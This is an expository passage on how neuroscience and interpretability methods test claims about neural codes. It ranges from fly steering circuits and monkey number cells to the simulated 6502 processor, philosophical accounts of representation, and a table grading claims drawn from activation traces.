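In a memory test, flies learned a direction from wind and had to keep to it after the wind stopped. Flies with silenced EPG cells could still turn into the wind but could not hold the direction afterwards. This suggests that flies need the compass to follow a remembered direction but not to respond directly to wind. Blocking the output of roughly ten of the 24 PFL3 cells had a smaller effect. These flies kept to 0.55 to 1.33 fewer of the six directions, about as the model predicted.

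In 2021, *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* had already proposed, from the connections alone, that PFL3 cells direct turns towards a goal and that a related type, PFL2, directs forward walking. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 cells, however, the flies turned in unpredictable directions and slowed down or stepped backwards.

In the formula above, the difference between the two sides is zero when the fly faces its goal, but also when it faces directly away, so it could be slow to turn round. PFL2 cells may solve this problem. Westeinde and colleagues found that these cells are most active when the fly faces away from its goal, and that flies turn quickly from that position. In their model, PFL2 cells amplify any small difference between left and right. The recordings and stimulation support this role, but the exact route of the amplification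 is still only proposed.

Nobody yet knows where the fly stores its goal. The FC2 bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term goal seemed unchanged, so FC2 cells may pass on a goal that the brain stores elsewhere, perhaps in connection strengths.

### Feedback through the world

When a fly turns, the bar moves across its view and the heading signal changes, which affects the next turn. The stages therefore form a loop, so a change at one stage can later affect that stage's own input.

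In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues stimulated cells that made the EPG bump jump to a new position, as if the fly had turned. DNa02 cells often fired a burst, and the fly then turned in the direction that would undo the apparent change. In 40% of trials, the bump returned to where it had started. An observer who compared only the start and end of one of these trials could conclude that the stimulation had done nothing.

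Feedback also means that the strength of a response can matter as much as its code. Suppose that at each step a fly corrects a fraction *k* of its error *e*:

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,e$$

If a fly starts 40 degrees off course, its next three errors are 20, 10 and 5 degrees with *k* = 0.5. With *k* = 1.5, it overshoots, and the errors are −20, 10 and −5. With *k* = 2.5, the errors grow to −60, 90 and −135, and the fly never reaches its goal, even though it encodes the error perfectly in all three cases.

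Westeinde and colleagues found the same trade-off in their model, where weak steering corrected errors slowly and strong steering overshot. Because PFL2 cells strengthen turning mainly when the error is large, the fly can turn quickly when it is far off course and gently when it is nearly on course.

In robots, the effects of slight steering can build up over time. Jeong and colleagues' steering changed the distance between the robot's hand and the white mug by about 9 millimetres over one series of movements. When they steered twice as strongly over six consecutive series, the final distance was 20 centimetres with steering in one direction and 9 centimetres in the other.

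The loop also limits how the data processing inequality applies over time. The inequality holds for a given set of inputs, but each movement brings new inputs. When a robot's arm moves a camera closer to an object, its state can gain information about that object.

Researchers can separate the steps by briefly breaking the loop. Mussells Pires and colleagues kept the bar fixed for two seconds after moving it, so that the fly's turns could not change what it saw. The patching study of robot models used only the first moment of each attempt. These tests isolate the path from sensor to movement, but researchers must also let the system run freely to see whether the effect lasts, grows or disappears.

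### Cells that count

Monkeys can judge which of two displays has more dots, and their brains contain at least two codes for the number. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region involved in attention and eye movements. Some cells fired more as the number of dots rose from 2 to 32, and others fired less. The effect appeared within about a tenth of a second and did not depend on the size, density or colour of the dots.

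Other cells respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002), in *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, trained monkeys to judge whether two successive displays had the same number of items. A cell might respond most strongly to three items, less to two or four, and still less to one or five. In *A Parieto-frontal Network for Visual Numerical Information in the Monkey*, Nieder and Miller (2004) found similar cells in the parietal cortex, where the number signal appeared earlier than in the prefrontal cortex.

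The first group of cells encodes number as a magnitude, and the second encodes it with units whose responses overlap. Verguts and Fias (2004), in *Representation of Number in Animals and Humans*, proposed a neural network that links the two encodings. Its first layer records where objects are, the next contains units whose activity depends on the total number of objects, and the last contains units that each respond most strongly to a particular number.

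A simple invented example shows how the last step could work. Suppose three cells respond only above 2, 3 and 4 items, and each fires more as the number rises. A later cell could combine them as

$$r(n) = \mathrm{ReLU}(n-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(n-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(n-4)$$

The result is 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0 for one to five items, respectively. The later cell responds most strongly to three items, although none of its inputs does.

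Experiments have shown that both kinds of cell exist, but the link between them is a proposal. The order of the signals in Nieder and Miller's study shows only that some number-selective cells respond before others. Roitman and colleagues also used a different task, in which the monkeys did not have to report the number, so the two codes may serve different purposes. A direct test would be to change the activity of the other kind of cell and check whether the preferred-number cells respond as if the number of dots had changed.

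### Decision signals that the brain may not need

Researchers also disagree about whether the brain uses a signal they can read from LIP. In a common experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and looks towards one of two targets to report which way most of the dots are moving. Many LIP cells gradually increase their firing as evidence builds up for one target, and researchers can use this activity to predict the monkey's choice.

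In *Dissociated Functional Significance of Decision-Related Activity in the Primate Dorsal Stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues used a drug to silence cells in LIP, and the monkeys' judgements of motion barely changed. Silencing the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, made their judgements much worse. The drug in LIP did affect a simpler task in which monkeys could choose either of two targets, so the drug was working.

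One interpretation is that LIP receives a copy of the decision without helping to make it, like the display register in the motor controller. Another is that LIP normally contributes but other areas can take over, as backup attention heads do in GPT-2.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found evidence for the second interpretation in *Deficits in Decision-Making Induced by Parietal Cortex Inactivation Are Compensated at Two Timescales*. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, using drugs and a genetic method. The monkeys' choices were clearly biased at first, but the bias faded during a session even though the cells were still silent, and it weakened over repeated sessions. Averaging over a whole session or many sessions could therefore hide an effect that was present at the start.

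This result is good evidence that LIP can influence these choices and that the brain can compensate for its loss. It doesn't show what LIP contributes, because a bias towards one side could come from a change in how the monkey weighs the motion, directs its attention or plans eye movements. To tell these apart, researchers could silence LIP for a fraction of a second at different points in a trial, before other areas have time to compensate, and measure whether the monkey gives less weight to the motion shown at that moment.

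## What a trace can show about function

It is hard to say what LIP contributes to a monkey's decision, partly because nobody has an independent account of what LIP does. Engineers have such an account of a computer chip, so a researcher can apply neuroscience methods to the chip and check the results against that account.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors using a wiring map that another team had made from photographs. They treated each transistor as a neuron and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal.

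### A processor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) The chip has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong, though some of the 186 might look as if they were. Its transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use.

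To see how the mistake arises, suppose a fault blocks the carry into the top bit of the chip's adder. The chip still gets 20 + 30 right, but 100 + 60 comes out as 32 instead of 160. Games that need a sum with that carry before their first frame will fail, while the others will start.

The 1,565 harmless transistors are just as easy to misread. Some may matter only after the first frame, or only in other programs.

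Neuroscientists often measure a cell's tuning by plotting how its firing varies with a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, much like cells in the visual system. But none of the five transistors they showed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspect that the transistors' activity and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game.

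They also described the whole chip's activity as a sum of six time-varying patterns and compared each with 25 known signals. Two patterns followed the chip's clock, which times its steps, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

These matches are correct, and the chip does use both signals, but the matches show when the chip acts and very little about what it computes. Jonas and Kording also chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they reported especially clear matches from 150 possible pairs.

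In the thought experiment *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to display video, but still doesn't know how the card works.

### How much the experiment proves

The experiment is a weaker criticism of today's methods than the paper's title suggests. Starting a game involves thousands of operations, so whether the game starts is a crude measure of what one transistor does. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

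Most of their other analyses only observed the chip. The transistors tuned to brightness are an example of one variable standing in for another, and further recording from the same games might not separate the two, however much was done.

They also looked for patterns without a hypothesis about the code. They point out that someone who understood binary and knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. The main criticism in *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) is that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what.

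The interventions researchers now use on neural networks would avoid several of these failures. Suppose the chip is about to add 5 to the 3 in its accumulator, the register that holds running results. Overwriting the 3 with a 9 should change the result from 8 to 14. Flipping only the bit worth 4 in the original 3 would turn it into a 7, so the result should be 12. A few such tests would identify the number and its binary code, and would give the same answers whichever game was running.

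A researcher could change the tuned transistors' activity and check whether the pixel's brightness changed as the tuning curve predicts. The clock and the counter that times the motor's pulses would both pass a test of only whether a part matters, but would fail one that required a particular new value to produce a particular new result.

However, interventions don't reveal which of the 3,510 transistors form the accumulator, or even that there is one. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) disturbed single transistors in the same simulated chip and recorded which others changed. The resulting map shows the direction of influence between transistors, which the wiring diagram doesn't, but it doesn't identify the numbers they represent or the sums they compute.

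#### Testing a supplied explanation

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) returned to the 6502 with explanations they already had. They compared simulations of its transistors, logic gates and instructions, running one instruction at a time. They also made false explanations, for example by fixing the accumulator's top bit at 0 in the lower-level simulation. Across ten kinds of system, they tested whether more than thirty measures could distinguish true explanations from false ones.

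Measures based on observation or probing did not do so reliably. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the usual score for patches with predicted results, also missed some false explanations. In one case, the system computes

$$m = 2x, \qquad z = m + 3$$

and the false explanation is

$$m = 3x, \qquad z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$$

Suppose *x* is 2 in the original run and 5 in the other run. Patching in *m* from the other run changes the system's output from 7 to 13, which the false explanation also predicts. Setting *m* directly to 6 exposes the error, because the system outputs 9 and the explanation predicts 7. The two explanations differ in substance if *m* is a register with known units, but in a neural network a researcher may be free to choose the units of *m*, in which case they differ only in their labels.

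Another test concerns the parts that an explanation leaves out. The explanation says that *x* determines *m* and *m* determines *y*, but the system actually computes

$$y = m \lor (a \oplus b)$$

where ∨ means "or" and ⊕ is exclusive-or. As long as *a* and *b* are equal, the second term is 0 and every patch to *m* works as predicted. Changing *a* alone reveals the hidden route. Only the measures that deliberately disturbed such supposedly irrelevant parts passed all six of the researchers' controlled tests.

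Rare errors take more tests to find. If an explanation fails in one case out of 100, about 300 random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

This is good evidence that interventions can check an explanation of a processor, but it doesn't solve Jonas and Kording's problem. All three simulations of the chip used the same register values as their variables, so the tests began with the quantities a neuroscientist would have to discover. Méloux and colleagues also note that a contrived enough mapping between system and explanation could still pass such tests, as Sutter and colleagues found with flexible maps.

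### What makes a state a representation?

Researchers often summarise a trace by saying that a state represents a variable, but they disagree about what this means. Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed cognitive scientists and concluded that the field uses the term in a confused and unclear way, according to Brain Inspired's *Representations in Minds and Brains*, a podcast episode about the debate. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, lists at least four meanings:

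- a person's thoughts and experiences
- a pattern of activity that varies with something of interest
- anything that plays a particular role, such as carrying information for a user
- a scheme that matches contents to physical states

Neuroscientists often use the second meaning and philosophers the third, so they can agree about an experiment but disagree about whether it found a representation.

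In a long philosophical tradition, a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that if carrying information is enough for representation, a successful probe is direct evidence that a language model represents something.

Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* describes the philosopher William Ramsey's worry that scientists call a state a representation whenever something regularly causes it. This condition is so easy to meet that the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap would have representations. A strict version of the condition also rules out mistaken representations, because a state can't carry the information that there is a fire when there isn't one.

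Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a state represents a variable only if it carries information about the variable, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could misrepresent the variable.

To test whether a system uses the information in a state, Harding would weaken that information, leave everything else in the state unchanged, and check whether the system does its task worse. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information, so the change has to weaken it for every successful probe that could plausibly read it the way they do. Leaving the rest unchanged is also difficult, because the same activations can carry several variables.

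The condition about misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the encoding from verb to noun should make the model accept the sentence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to one task makes the concept less general. For example, Llama seems to use the same circles for sums in months, 24-hour times and plain addition, and a single representation explains more than three separate ones would. The paper also rejects the condition about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. The models that miscount objects give this some support, because probes could often read the right count from models that gave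 the wrong answer.

Nicholas Shea requires a representation to have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and to interact with other internal states in some process. Both the relation and the interaction must help the system perform a task or function. In his 2018 book, the function has to be an outcome that the system produces robustly and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. Baker, Lansdell and Kording made a similar proposal for neuroscience in 2022, requiring correlation, an effect on behaviour and a purpose.

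The requirement about history is the hardest to test. The count curve in Chaudhari's small transformer gives some evidence, because it formed as the model learned to break lines. But a by-product of training could also appear at that time. A better test would be to damage the count code and continue training two copies of the network, one on wrapped text and one on text without line breaks. If training preserves the code because it helps with line breaks, the code should return only in the first copy.

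It is also unclear which training determines a language model's function, because models first learn to predict text and then go through further training with other goals. As Harding observes, they also perform tasks that nobody trained them to do, which makes the relevant function harder to identify than a thermostat's.

Shea also counts structural correspondence as an exploitable relation. In a map, for example, the distances between points correspond to distances between places. Artiga (2026) explains that philosophers developed the idea of structural representation partly in reply to critics who want to drop representations altogether. The idea is supposed to pick out processes that would be hard to explain without representations.

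A system may not use a correspondence that an observer can see in its encoding. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that the system's operations are sensitive to. For instance, Llama represents the weekdays in a circle, and the order of the days may be part of the code even if the spacing between them is not.

### Is the code only in the observer's description?

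The neuroscientist Romain Brette rejects much of this vocabulary. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), he argues that a neural code is a relation an experimenter sees by comparing a cell's activity with a stimulus, while the brain has only the activity. The relation also depends on the experiment. If a cell fires more when an object is brighter or larger, its firing rate encodes brightness only while the experimenter keeps the size fixed. Brette adds that a chain of codes describes the brain poorly, because brain activity runs in loops and actions change what the animal senses next.

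Interventions partly answer the first objection. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced a count of 42 with another count, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its decision about the line break. That dependence would exist in the model even if nobody had plotted the curve. The observer still supplies the label "characters in the line", and another label might predict the same results, as with 2*x* and 3*x*. Each further intervention whose result fits one label but not another leaves the observer less choice in how to describe the model.

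The objection about context is correct, and researchers can address it by varying the context. If they change both brightness and size, they will find that the cell's firing rate alone doesn't determine either. Other cells may resolve the ambiguity, so the result limits claims about that cell but not about the whole brain.

The objection about loops applies more to flies and robots than to a single pass through a transformer, whose layers run in order. Even in flies, researchers can hold the landmark still and study one direction of influence at a time.

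Some philosophers defend talk of representation more modestly, on the grounds that it helps scientists build and understand models of the brain's causal structure. For language models, Harding leaves open whether such talk is entirely misleading. If it is, we might be able to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its activations, or its inputs and outputs, but not in terms of an algorithm that works on meaningful variables. The successful interventions on counts and sums make this less likely for those tasks, though not for every task a model performs.

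### When does a network have a world model?

The phrase "world model" causes similar disputes. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experiments can test. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera view of a room, and its world model might be its position on a simple floor plan.

Let *w* be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and $f_1$ the network's computation up to some stage. The stage contains a world model if

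$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi_1(w)$$

where $\varphi_1(w)$ is the simplified description of the world and *g* is a simple function, such as a linear probe. In practice, the two sides need to match only approximately.

By itself, this requires little more than a successful probe, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- A world model is **learned** if no equally simple function can read it from the input. The number of objects in a very simple picture can fail this test, as Che and colleagues found.
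- It is **emergent** if no equally simple function can read it from the output. A sum inside a network trained to output sums would fail.
- It is **causal** if it determines some aspect of the output.
- It is **local** if it works only for some states of the world. The researchers suspect that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

One example of a causal model is a neuron in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's activity followed the reviewer's sentiment, and fixing it at different values made the network write positive or negative text.

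If $f_2$ is the rest of the network and *h* picks out the aspect of the output, such as its sentiment, the causal condition is

$$h\big(f_2(z)\big) = \varphi_2\big(g(z)\big)$$

for some function $\varphi_2$ and every state *z*. If *z* covers only states that real inputs produce, an unused copy of a variable, such as the motor's display register, can also satisfy this equation. Li and colleagues accordingly suggest testing other states too.

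If two copies of a variable always match, telling them apart requires a state where they differ, which the system never produces on its own. This seems to conflict with the advice to avoid such states. A sensible compromise is to give each copy a value it normally takes, so that only the combination is unusual.

The definition doesn't refer to purpose or require the network to predict what would happen if it acted. It also doesn't count good performance as evidence, since a program could play perfect noughts and crosses from a table of moves without modelling the board.

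### Grading the claims in a published trace

The accounts of representation have different criteria, but a reader can often avoid the dispute by asking which specific claim the evidence supports. This table lists the claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Usual overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| The count is decodable here | A stated kind of probe, tested on new inputs and new values, that beats shuffled labels | "The model knows the count" |
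| It has this form | Probes for rival forms, and tests on values missing from the training data | "The code is a circle", after a search for circles only |
| The system has worked it out by this stage | Much lower scores on the raw input, earlier stages and an untrained network; inputs that separate the count from related variables | "This layer computes it", when attention may have copied it from another token |
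| This state affects the output | A patch or ablation with a larger effect than random changes of the same size | "This is the Donkey Kong transistor" |
| The output follows the encoded value | Several new values with results predicted in advance, including some that should change nothing; tests of the whole state and of the parts left out | "The system relies on this copy alone" |
| This stage computes it | Separate control of the inputs just before the stage and of the result just after it; an account of how the stage's parts produce the result | "This is the algorithm", when the study has found only its location |
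| This stage computes it for that purpose | All of the above, a benefit to the task on ordinary inputs, and evidence that training or selection kept the stage because of that benefit | "The network built this in order to do the task" |

A trace can satisfy a lower row without satisfying every row above it. In the vision transformer that counts shapes, patching activations changed the answer even at tokens from which probes could decode little. A single study can also satisfy different rows for different variables. The trace of Llama's month problems gives good evidence that the output follows the encoded sum and that the layer 18 MLP helps compute it, but it supports a much weaker claim about how the model turns that sum into a month.

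A claim that a variable is absent needs evidence that the test could have detected it. Su and Zhang tested whether video features encode how fast a drone is approaching or moving away. The best correlation on new data was 0.080, but they calculated that their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, and they checked this limit by adding artificial signals of known strength. The low correlation could therefore mean either that the features don't encode the variable or that the experiment was too small to detect it.
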